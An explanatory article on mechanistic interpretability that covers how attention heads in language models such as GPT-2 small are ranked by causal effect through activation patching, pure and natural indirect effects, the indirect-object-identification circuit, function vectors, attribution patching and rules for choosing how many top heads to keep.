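# Ranking attention heads by causal effect, and whether the top heads are the causal locus of a behaviour

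## Attention heads, activation patching and indirect effects

Ranking attention heads by causal effect is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. A researcher picks something a language model does, such as completing a sentence with the right name, then changes the output of one attention head at a time and measures how much the model's answer changes. Papers often treat the heads with the largest effects as the place in the model where the behaviour happens. Whether a ranking can support that claim depends on what the effects measure.

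### What a head computes

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as the sum of two embeddings, one for the token's identity and one for its position, and each layer then adds to it. A layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

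Much of the evidence on head rankings comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. It has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 heads in all. The label L9H6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes each head by four matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K determine where the head attends. W_Q turns the vector at the current position into a query, and W_K turns the vectors at this position and each earlier one into keys. A softmax over the matches between the query and the keys gives attention weights that sum to one. The value matrix W_V and the output projection W_O determine what the head writes. W_V maps the vector at each position to a shorter one, which in GPT-2 small is a twelfth of the width of the residual stream. The head averages these short vectors using its attention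 weights, maps the average back to full width with W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

If x_i is the residual stream entering layer i and h_ij is the function that head j computes, the attention step replaces x_i with

x_i + h_i1(x_i) + h_i2(x_i) + … + h_i12(x_i).

Since this is a sum, no head overwrites another's output. What a head adds in layer 2 is still part of the vector at layer 9, unless something in between adds the opposite. All heads in a layer take the same x_i as input, so a head can influence heads in later layers but not other heads in its own layer.

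*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of one head using another's output. GPT-2 splits "Nathan" into "N" and "athan". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" it predicts "athan" with far more confidence than after a bare "N". In the simplest account, a previous-token head at the position of "athan" attends one step back and adds a vector that encodes "the token before this one is N". At the second "N", an induction head in a later layer has a query that matches this vector, so it attends to "athan" and raises that token's logit. If a researcher disrupts the previous-token head, the induction head attends to the wrong place, even though the researcher has not changed it directly.

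### Patching, ablation and the logit difference

Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run of the model with its activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the other prompt while overwriting one activation with the saved one. The researcher checks how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" have changed, then repeats the process for the next component. By convention, the prompt that elicits the behaviour is called the clean prompt, and the altered one is called the corrupted prompt.

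The choice of prompts determines which components activation patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads with one about the country Joe Biden leads. Patching between the two finds components that handle the politician's identity, but misses components that represent only that the answer is a country. Their activations are the same in both runs, so swapping them changes nothing, and a head of this kind scores zero even if the answer depends on it.

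A patched activation also reflects the earlier computation that produced it. Heimersheim and Nanda sketch a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 turns the combination into the answer. Patching the neuron's clean activation into a corrupted run restores the answer completely. Patching in the head's clean output does not, because "Peace" is still missing from that run. The neuron's patch has the full effect because its clean activation already incorporates the head's output.

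Ablation needs only one prompt. Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to an average over some dataset. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on a component's average output as effectively a constant. They instead used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same grammatical template but three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar and removes the information about who is who. But no actual input produces the average activation, so mean ablation does not fit the definitions of indirect effect below, which require a second prompt.

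Researchers also have to reduce the output to a single number, usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the right token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this metric partly because it can detect components that push against the right answer. The logit difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, so 0 means the tokens are equally likely, and 0.69 means the right token is about twice as likely as the wrong one.

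### Total effect, PIE and NIE

The clean prompt is a, the corrupted prompt is a', the head under study is M, and the output score is Y. M(a) is the head's output on the clean prompt, and Y(a', M(a)) is the score when the model runs on the corrupted prompt with the head's output replaced by M(a). *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) defines three quantities from four such runs, each averaged over many prompt pairs.

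- Total effect: TE = Y(a) − Y(a'). This is how far the score moves when the whole prompt changes.
- Pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'). The model runs on the corrupted prompt with one clean head, and the PIE is the part of the behaviour that comes back. Interpretability researchers call this denoising.
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')). The model runs on the clean prompt with one corrupted head, and the NIE is the part of the behaviour that goes missing. This is noising.

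In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) treat the PIE as a measure of sufficiency and the NIE as a measure of necessity, and compute Y as a logit difference at the final position. They apply both measures to the heads of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

A head's PIE and NIE can differ because later layers process the residual stream through softmaxes and other nonlinear functions, so the effect of one head's output depends on what else is in the stream. If the score were a sum of separate contributions from the heads, the two measures would be equal for every head. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, reports a mean PIE of 2.575 and a mean NIE of 0.294 for head L9H9 in GPT-2 small, on the same 1,000 prompt pairs. Because of such gaps, the two measures can rank heads quite differently.

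The names of these effects are easy to confuse. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, introduced the term "natural indirect effect" with a medical example. A drug gives patients headaches, patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. To isolate the effect through aspirin, one withholds the drug but gives each patient the aspirin they would have taken if given the drug. With the drug as a, no drug as a' and aspirin as M, this effect is Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), the PIE. The word "pure" is older. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) reports that Robins and Greenland defined a "pure direct effect" in 1992, and that Pearl adopted the definition but changed "pure" to "natural". The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele kept "pure" for the indirect effect as well, and both 2026 papers follow his usage.

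| Formula | Procedure | Also known as |
|---|---|---|
| PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | clean head into corrupted run (denoising) | natural indirect effect, in Pearl and in much early interpretability work |
| NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | corrupted head into clean run (noising) | total indirect effect, in VanderWeele |

Swapping the labels a and a' turns the PIE into the NIE with its sign reversed. A reader can therefore learn very little from the name a paper uses, and has to check which prompt the model ran on and which prompt supplied the head's activation.

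### A worked example: "The nurse said that"

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's framework to language models to study gender bias in GPT-2. Given "The nurse said that", the model assigned "he" a probability of about 3.1% as the next word and "she" 22.4%, a he/she ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. Vig and colleagues expressed the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Measured as a logit difference ("he" minus "she"), the total effect is 4.55, a rise from about −1.98 to 2.57.

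To find how much of the whole prompt's effect passes through a single head, we call "The man said that" a and "The nurse said that" a'. We run the nurse prompt, overwrite the head's output with its output from the man prompt, and measure the ratio again. In an invented example, the ratio doubles from 0.14 to 0.28. On the proportional scale, the PIE is then 0.28/0.14 − 1 = 1, roughly 1% of the total effect. On the logit scale, it is 0.69, about 15% of the total.

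To measure the NIE, we run the man prompt with the head's output from the nurse prompt. If the head again changes the ratio by a factor of two, the ratio drops by 6.55, from 13.1 to 6.55. For the PIE, the ratio rose by only 0.14, although the head's multiplicative contribution was the same. The logit difference changes by 0.69 in both cases. Some disagreement between PIE and NIE can therefore come from the output scale alone, which is another reason to prefer the logit difference.

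The single-head step is an illustration, since Vig and colleagues patched neurons on the profession prompts. They studied heads on different sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the candidate endings were "was caring" and "was screaming" and the intervention changed "she" to "he". They swapped only the attention weights, so where a head attended changed but the values it copied still came from the original sentence. Their NIE is the PIE in the table above. They computed it for each head alone and then for growing groups of heads.

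### The IOI task and its 26 heads

The most thoroughly studied behaviour in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right completion is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John, who appears twice, is the subject (S). Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which means the right name was typically about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

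A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 heads in seven classes carry out roughly this procedure.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | copy information about the subject's first mention to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | at the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
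| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | produce the same signal by a different route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | carry that signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
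| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | contribute little normally, and take over when the name movers are out of action |

Wang and colleagues assigned these labels using path patching, rather than by ranking heads by PIE or NIE. Path patching is a variant of activation patching in which the patched head can affect only a chosen target, such as the logits or another head's query, while all other heads keep their original outputs. They first found the heads that act directly on the answer, then the heads that act on those, and so on towards the input. At each stage they also looked at attention patterns and ran further tests. The name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. When the researchers simulated full attention to a single name, each name mover's output had that name among its top five tokens more than 95% of the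 time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Some labels have less evidence behind them. L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9 have blurry attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues marked them as "fuzzy" members of their classes. They found the backup name movers when they knocked out all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then kept the eight heads outside the other classes whose direct effect after the knockout exceeded 2%, a cut-off they described as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers, and one of the others, L11H2, mostly copies the subject, which is the wrong answer.

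The inventory also leaves out the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues did not try to explain. Knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model gave "John" the higher logit. Removing any other single MLP had little effect, but removing all the later ones together also left the model unable to do the task.

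## How heads are scored and ranked by absolute indirect effect

Wang and colleagues needed several rounds of path patching and a lot of manual inspection to find their 26 heads. Ranking heads by indirect effect takes much less judgement, because the researcher makes a few choices at the start and a short loop then scores and ranks the heads.

### The procedure

1. Collect N pairs of clean and corrupted prompts.
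2. Choose the output score Y, usually a logit difference.
3. Choose the token positions at which to patch.
4. Choose the direction: clean head into corrupted run (PIE), or corrupted head into clean run (NIE).
5. For each pair, run the model on both prompts, and save both scores and every head's output.
6. For each pair i and each head h, run the model once more with only that head's output replaced. Subtract the scores to get one effect, e(h, i).
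7. Average over the pairs: s(h) = [e(h, 1) + … + e(h, N)] / N.
8. Sort the heads by |s(h)|, largest first.

For a model with H heads, step 5 takes two forward passes per pair and step 6 takes H, so N pairs take N × (H + 2) passes. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so 1,000 pairs take 146,000 passes. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, so the same 1,000 pairs would take about 5.1 million passes, each through a far larger network. Measuring both PIE and NIE nearly doubles the total, and scoring each head separately at each token position multiplies the step 6 passes by the number of tokens in the prompt.

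A head's score depends on which token positions are patched. In its IOI experiments, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* replaced a head's output at all positions at once. Other researchers patch only at the last token, where the model makes its prediction. That is easier to reason about, but it misses whatever a head does earlier in the sentence. For example, a previous-token head's useful output is at the token right after the first "John", so a patch at the last token doesn't change it.

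### The average indirect effect and function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues introduced a widely used version of this score in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They studied in-context learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples, such as words paired with their antonyms, and then a new word for which the model must give the answer. Their corrupted prompts contain the same kind of examples with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer demonstrate a task.

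They first average each head's output at the last token over many clean prompts for a task t. Call this mean m(h, t). They then run a shuffled prompt p, whose right answer is y, with head h's output replaced by the mean, and record how much the probability of y rises. They call this the causal indirect effect:

CIE(h, p) = P(y | p, with h set to m(h, t)) − P(y | p)

The average indirect effect, AIE(h), is the mean of this quantity over the shuffled prompts of each task and then over all tasks. Like the PIE, it is a denoising score, but the inserted activation is an average over many clean prompts rather than the head's output on one matched prompt. Averaging should remove the influence of the particular example words and keep what the prompts for a task have in common. The score is measured in probability rather than logit difference, and it keeps its sign. Todd and colleagues select the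 heads with the highest AIE, not the highest absolute AIE.

They then add the selected heads' mean outputs together. If A is the set of selected heads, the function vector for task t is

v(t) = sum of m(h, t) over all h in A.

Summing the m(h, t) makes sense because each is already in the form the head writes to the residual stream, and the model combines head outputs by adding them. To test the vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt that contained no examples. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 448 heads, a vector built from ten heads raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average of the whole residual stream at the same layer raised it to 9.5%. In Llama 2 70B, a vector built from 100 heads raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries the model answered correctly when given ten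 proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) applied this method to two models that take images as well as text, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. The models had to name the object that stands in a given relation to another, such as "above". Todd and colleagues had ranked heads by an average over all tasks, which favours heads that many tasks share. Fu and colleagues instead ranked heads separately for each relation, which can pick up specialised heads, and kept the top ten. On images of objects held out from training, the resulting vectors gave Qwen3-VL 23.3% accuracy, against 21.3% for ordinary in-context examples. Accuracy reached 72.2% after the researchers fine-tuned the vectors themselves. Most of that gain came from training rather than from the ranking,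 so it is weak evidence about the heads used to build the original vectors.

### Dropping the sign

Both of these papers needed signed scores, because they were choosing outputs to add to the model. An absolute ranking treats a head that raises the right answer and a head that lowers it as equals. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report NIEs for GPT-2 small on the IOI task that show how much this can matter. Here are four of the heads in order of absolute NIE:

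| Head | Class | Mean NIE (logit difference) |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.25 |
| L11H10 | negative name mover | −0.83 |
| L11H2 | backup name mover | −0.36 |
| L9H9 | name mover | +0.29 |

A negative NIE means the model does better with the head corrupted. Corrupting L10H7 raises the logit difference by 1.25, which multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 3.5. Ranking by absolute NIE puts three heads that favour the wrong name above L9H9, which favours the right one. L9H9 has the highest PIE of all 144 heads, but comes 12th in a signed NIE ranking. Ranking by absolute PIE would keep L9H9 above both negative name movers, whose PIEs are −0.8 and −1.6. Those two heads would still outrank many heads that favour the right name.

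Whether this is a fault depends on what the list is for. If it is meant to find every head that influences the logit difference, L10H7 belongs near the top. It has a large effect on the answer, and an account of the model's behaviour on IOI that left it out would predict the wrong logit difference. In *AtP*, a Google DeepMind paper on faster patching, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use absolute effects because they want to measure causal importance, and they treat direction as a separate matter.

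Ranking heads by absolute effect can also mislead someone choosing which to amplify or suppress. Scaling up L10H7, or adding its mean output to a function vector, would probably make the model worse at IOI. Ablating the top heads of an absolute list removes heads that oppose the behaviour along with heads that support it, and the two changes partly offset each other. A researcher can avoid both problems by printing the signed score next to the absolute rank.

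A recent study of a rather different model shows that a large unsigned effect can also be hard to interpret. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, examined TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts a number for a new row of a table after reading labelled rows. The regression model has 18 layers, and the attention module they studied has three heads in each. In one of their datasets, the target is the square of the sum of 50 features. They corrupted the input by shifting ten of the features, patched in one clean head at a time, and reported how much of the gap between the corrupted and clean predictions each patch closed:

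(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The largest positive effect was 13.2%, for Head 0 at layer 5. The two largest effects in absolute value were negative, at −25.5% for Head 1 at layer 17 and −18.5% for Head 2 at layer 13. A ranking by absolute effect would therefore start with two heads whose clean outputs, when inserted, moved the prediction further from the clean one.

These heads do not necessarily work against the right answer the way L10H7 does. Gupta and colleagues suggest that by those layers the corrupted run has diverged so far from the clean one that a clean activation no longer fits and disrupts the computation. They still treat Head 2's deviation and unusually concentrated attention at layer 13 as a sign that the layer is active. This is a fair use of an unsigned effect, which supports the claim that changing the head changes the output, but not the claim that the head's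 clean output carries part of the answer.

### Averages that cancel

Step 8 takes the absolute value after averaging. Some researchers take it before averaging, and the two scores can differ a lot. Suppose three heads have these effects on four prompt pairs (the numbers are invented):

| Head | Effects on the four pairs | Absolute value of the mean | Mean of the absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
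| A | +2, −2, +2, −2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | +1.6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Head A ranks last by one score and first by the other because it has a strong effect on every prompt, but the direction of that effect depends on the prompt. Perhaps it makes the model more likely to output whichever name comes first in the sentence, which is the right answer half the time.

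Kramár and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio, which is 1 minus the absolute value of the summed effects divided by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1 for head A and 0 for heads B and C. They found frequent cancellation on the IOI task in Pythia, a family of open models that they tested at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Their paper defines a component's true contribution as the absolute value of the mean effect, but its fast estimate averages absolute values, so that estimation errors on different prompts are less likely to cancel and hide an important component.

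Sometimes researchers want effects to cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking which of two animals is bigger. The answer is affected both by parts of the model that store facts about animals and by parts that favour common words. If the dataset also contains each question with "smaller" in place of "bigger", the preference for common words helps on one version and hurts on the other, so averaging before taking the absolute value cancels its effect. But a mechanism of interest can disappear in the same way if it helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

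Averaging absolute values inflates the scores of noisy heads. If a head's effect is pure noise around zero, its mean effect approaches zero as the number of prompts grows, but its mean absolute effect does not shrink. Neither score is good at finding head C, which matters on only one prompt in four. Kramár and colleagues saw a few real components like this, which responded only to one particular name.

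### Leaving out the baseline

Both the PIE and the AIE subtract the score of the unpatched run. If a researcher skips the subtraction and ranks heads by the patched score alone, every head's mean score is too high by the same constant, the mean of Y(a'):

mean of Y(a', M(a)) = PIE + mean of Y(a')

Adding a constant to every score leaves a signed ranking unchanged but can change an absolute one. Suppose the mean logit difference on the corrupted prompts is −2, and three heads have PIEs of +1.5, +0.5 and −1. With the baseline subtracted, the absolute order is +1.5, −1, +0.5. Without the subtraction, the three heads score −0.5, −1.5 and −3, and the head that does most to restore the behaviour drops from first to last.

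The error depends on the baseline's sign and size. If the baseline is positive and larger in magnitude than any negative effect, every score is positive, and taking absolute values leaves the signed ranking unchanged. If it is negative enough to make every score negative, taking absolute values reverses that ranking. Probabilities are never negative, so an AIE without its baseline term would always give the signed order, whether or not the researcher took absolute values.

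Many papers divide each head's indirect effect by the total effect to get a score between 0 and 1. If the researcher averages over prompt pairs before dividing, this doesn't change the ranking, because every head's score is scaled by the same factor. Dividing within each pair before averaging gives extra weight to pairs whose clean and corrupted scores are close together, and a few such pairs can dominate the average.

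### Attribution patching

Running one forward pass per head per prompt pair takes a lot of compute in large models, and doing the same for units smaller than heads is infeasible. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 DeepMind model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022 to avoid this computation, uses the gradient to estimate the effect of each patch instead of running it.

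Let g be the gradient of the score Y with respect to head M's output, taken in the clean run. It gives the rate at which Y changes as each coordinate of the output changes. Multiplying each coordinate's rate by the actual difference between the clean and corrupted outputs, and summing over coordinates, gives a first-order estimate of the NIE:

NIE ≈ (M(a) − M(a')) · g

One forward pass on each prompt gives M(a) and M(a') for every head, and one backward pass gives g for every head. Each pair therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many heads there are. If we take the gradient in the corrupted run instead, we estimate the PIE.

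The formula assumes that Y changes linearly between the clean and the corrupted value. Kramár and colleagues describe two common ways this assumption fails and produces false negatives, which are components with a large true effect but a small estimated effect.

One source of error in the linear estimate is saturated attention. When a single key varies, a head's attention weight on that token is an S-shaped function of the match between key and query. If the match is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is only 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, more than 40 times too small. The problem is worst when patching queries and keys, because they feed directly into the softmax. Head outputs reach a softmax only in later layers, mixed with everything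 else in the residual stream.

The other failure comes from cancellation inside a single run. Suppose a component raises the score by 10 through its own contribution to the output and lowers it by 9 through its influence on later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the linear estimate of the second part is off by 10% and comes out at −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

Kramár and colleagues call their corrected version AtP\*. For queries and keys, it computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from that point on, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To reduce errors from cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If the effect that cancelled the component's contribution ran through the blocked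 layer, the estimate from that pass becomes large again. Kramár and colleagues recommend only the attention fix for attention components measured over many prompts, because this kind of cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt and averaging over prompts already reduces it.

The researcher sorts components by the absolute value of their estimated effects, then works down the list with real activation patching to filter out false positives. In Llama 2 70B with 1,000 prompt pairs, estimating every head and then patching the top 100 would take about 103,000 passes, roughly 2% of the number needed to patch every head. Sorting by absolute value makes sense even for someone who wants only helpful heads, because real patching gives a signed effect for each candidate, and the researcher can then re-sort the candidates by signed effect.

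Patching only the top-ranked heads cannot reveal a head that the estimate ranked too low. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the remaining components together. They compare runs where a given component is patched with runs where it is not, and use a statistical test to bound the largest effect they could have missed. The comparison assumes that the components' effects roughly add up.

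In the AtP\* paper's tests on Pythia models, attribution patching found the components with the largest effects with less compute than any of the other methods, and AtP\* generally improved on it. The tests measured success against full activation patching in the noising direction and did not check whether the top components matched those that human researchers had identified. On IOI, AtP\* did notably worse with denoising, and the researchers had no satisfactory explanation. A researcher who wants to rank heads by PIE therefore has less reason to rely on AtP\*.

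### Direct effects and effects through later heads

An indirect effect covers everything that follows from changing one head's output, including the reactions of all later layers. Path patching can separate these routes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network of two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to a residual stream. Written out in full, the output is

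f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Numbering the copies gives

f1(f0(x₃) + x₂) + f0(x₁) + x₀.

Replacing x₁ with the corrupted input changes only f0's direct contribution to the output, while replacing x₃ changes only its contribution through f1. Ordinary activation patching of f0 changes both contributions at once.

"Indirect" has two meanings here. In causal mediation analysis, the head's whole effect on the output is "indirect" because the prompt acts on the output through the head. Researchers who study paths start from the head instead, so they call the route through x₁ its direct effect and the route through x₃ an indirect one.

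The two kinds of measurement favour different heads. The IOI name movers have large direct effects, but a ranking by direct effect would largely miss the S-inhibition heads, which work through them. Anything a head writes at an earlier position has zero direct effect, since the model computes its prediction only from the last position. Kramár and colleagues point out that measuring direct effects for every component at once takes little compute, but cannot locate components that affect the output only through others. Ordinary patching measures total effect, so it can give a small score to a component with a large direct effect if later layers compensate for the change. Kramár and colleagues found two neurons in Pythia-12B, among those that plain attribution patching had most seriously underestimated, with direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects.

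The heads that Todd and colleagues selected also seem to act through later layers. Adding function vectors in the early or middle layers raised accuracy, but adding them in late layers had a much smaller effect. If the vectors simply contained the answer, adding them late should have worked about as well, so the researchers conclude that the vectors trigger computations in later layers.

A correct list of heads doesn't show which paths into them matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the simple account of induction described earlier, using a two-layer model with only attention heads. They corrupted every path into the two induction heads except those the account requires. On their scale, 0% means the account is as inaccurate as assuming that the induction heads do nothing, and 100% means the same loss as the full model on every example. The simple account scored 28.2%. Adding paths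 through first-layer heads that attend only to the relevant tokens themselves raised this to 48.6%. Both versions had the right induction heads but left out more than half of what those heads were responding to.

### How the metric and the corruption change the ranking

In 2023, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* was the first to test systematically how much a ranking depends on the metric and the corruption. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it compared two ways of corrupting the second mention of the subject. One replaced it with the other name, giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. The other added random noise to the token's embedding. It averaged each head's PIE over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

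With the swapped name, the logit difference detected both negative name movers, but the probability of the right answer detected only one, probably because a probability close to zero has little room to fall. If the right name has a probability of 2% in the corrupted run and there are only two candidates, a head that raises the logit difference by 1 adds 3.3 percentage points, while a head that lowers it by 1 subtracts only 1.3. Todd and colleagues' AIE is also a difference in probabilities, so it probably understates the effect of heads that lower the right answer's probability, though this hardly matters for selecting the most helpful heads.

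The results also depended on the type of corruption. With probability as the metric, adding noise detected none of the three name movers and two of the four S-inhibition heads, while swapping the name detected one name mover and three S-inhibition heads. With noise, the duplicate-token head L0H10 also appeared to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had evidence that it helps. Its usual attention to the first "John" had largely disappeared. The paper's explanation is that noisy embeddings are unlike anything in the model's training and break its normal mechanisms, so the paper recommends swapping in real tokens. All the detected heads were among the 26, but no combination of metric and corruption came close to recovering the full set.

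Corrupting a prompt with real tokens still leaves a choice of which tokens to use. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrated this in 2024 with a pair of politicians, and 2026 results from Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how far the choice can reorder heads. They compared swapping the name with a corruption that puts three unrelated names in the sentence, so that no name occurs twice. The induction head L5H5 has the second-highest NIE in GPT-2 small with three unrelated names, but none of the model's four induction heads is in the top 26 with the swapped name. The swapped sentence still contains a repeated name, so a head that signals repetition does much the same thing in the clean and corrupted runs.

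The choice of corrupted prompt also affects how much the patching direction matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed the rank correlation between NIE and PIE across all heads, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it was 0.919 with the swapped name and 0.509 with three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, with unrelated names, it fell to 0.15. On a task where the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, it was 0.996 in GPT-2 small. Nearly identical prompts give rankings that hardly depend on direction, but those rankings can miss whole classes of heads.

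A corruption can also fail. Gupta and colleagues first tried to corrupt their 50-feature dataset by replacing half the features with random values. Some predictions rose and others fell, leaving a mean gap of only about −0.05 between the clean and corrupted runs, compared with −1.81 when they shifted ten features in the same direction. Dividing by such a small gap sometimes produced impressive-looking recovery percentages, but the peaks moved when the researchers changed the random seed, so they discarded the results.

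## Choosing K and limiting the list to different layers

After ranking the heads by absolute indirect effect, the researcher still has to choose how many of the top heads to keep (K). Papers sometimes report K as a fact about the model, as in "ten heads account for this behaviour", but K depends partly on the rule used to choose it. Some researchers also limit how many heads can come from one layer, which can replace most of the heads on the list.

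### Fixed numbers, percentages and thresholds

The simplest rule is to keep a fixed number of heads, K. Todd and colleagues kept ten heads in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B, and Fu and colleagues kept ten for each visual relation. A fixed K makes lists easy to compare, but it returns K heads whatever their scores, even in a network with random weights. The same K also covers very different fractions of different models. Ten heads are 7% of GPT-2 small but 0.2% of Llama 2 70B. Choosing a percentage of heads instead keeps the fraction constant. Todd and colleagues' two values of K are both about 2% of the heads in the model.

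With a threshold, K varies with the behaviour, and the list can be long or empty. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* used a relative threshold of two standard deviations from the mean. One very strong head increases the standard deviation, which can raise the threshold enough to exclude weaker heads. Suppose five of GPT-2 small's 144 heads have an effect of 0.4 and the rest have none. The threshold is then about 0.16, and all five pass. If a sixth head has an effect of 3, the threshold rises to about 0.55 and excludes the other five.

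An absolute threshold doesn't have this problem. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one in *HydraHead* on Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 16 heads. They wanted to reduce the compute the model needs for long documents by converting most of its heads to linear attention, which compresses all earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. Linear attention is bad at finding exact details in a long text, so they needed to know which heads retrieval depends on. They hid a fact, such as a number, in a long document, asked the model for it, and replaced one head's output at a time with its output from a run on a document containing a different fact. Each head's score was the share of the logit gap between the two runs that this replacement removed. They held all later attention outputs fixed while measuring the score, and used path patching to find heads that act through other heads.

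A head counted as critical if its score was at least 1%. Of the 448 heads, 29 met this standard, 407 scored below 0.5%, and 12 fell in between. Halving the threshold would therefore lengthen the list to at most 41 heads. This is a sizeable change in K, but about 90% of the heads stay off the list either way. Readers can't make this check if a paper gives only the final list.

Heads near the cut-off can easily change places, so the difference between the last head on a list and the first head left out is often not worth interpreting. Tan and colleagues found that a ranking from only six prompt pairs had a correlation of 0.92 with one from 32 pairs, but when they varied the document's length, the set of top heads was more stable than their exact ranks. They also warn that bf16, a low-precision number format, can give heads with different effects the same score.

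### Finding the point where the curve flattens

A researcher can also plot a cumulative curve and set K where it flattens. One version of the curve adds up the single-head scores from the top of the list, which takes no further runs. The other measures the joint effect of patching the top head, then the top two together, then the top three, and so on.

The summed curve always flattens if the scores are absolute effects in descending order, because each new head adds no more than the one before. Its shape shows how concentrated the single-head scores are, but not how many heads together produce the behaviour. The joint curve can rise, fall or jump, so it tests the list as a group.

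Researchers often pick the bend in the sorted scores by eye, but formal rules exist. *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026) describes one from Localization Heads, an earlier method for selecting heads in models that take images as well as text. To set the cut-off, the method sorts the heads' scores, draws a straight line from the first point to the last, and picks the point farthest from the line.

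The K this rule gives depends on how many heads are plotted. For example, if a researcher plots only five heads, with effects of 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.10, the farthest point is the fourth, which leaves three heads above the cut-off, so K is three. If the plot includes all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and the other 139 score zero, the farthest point is the sixth, so K is five.

### TOP-K and GREEDY selection in GPT-2

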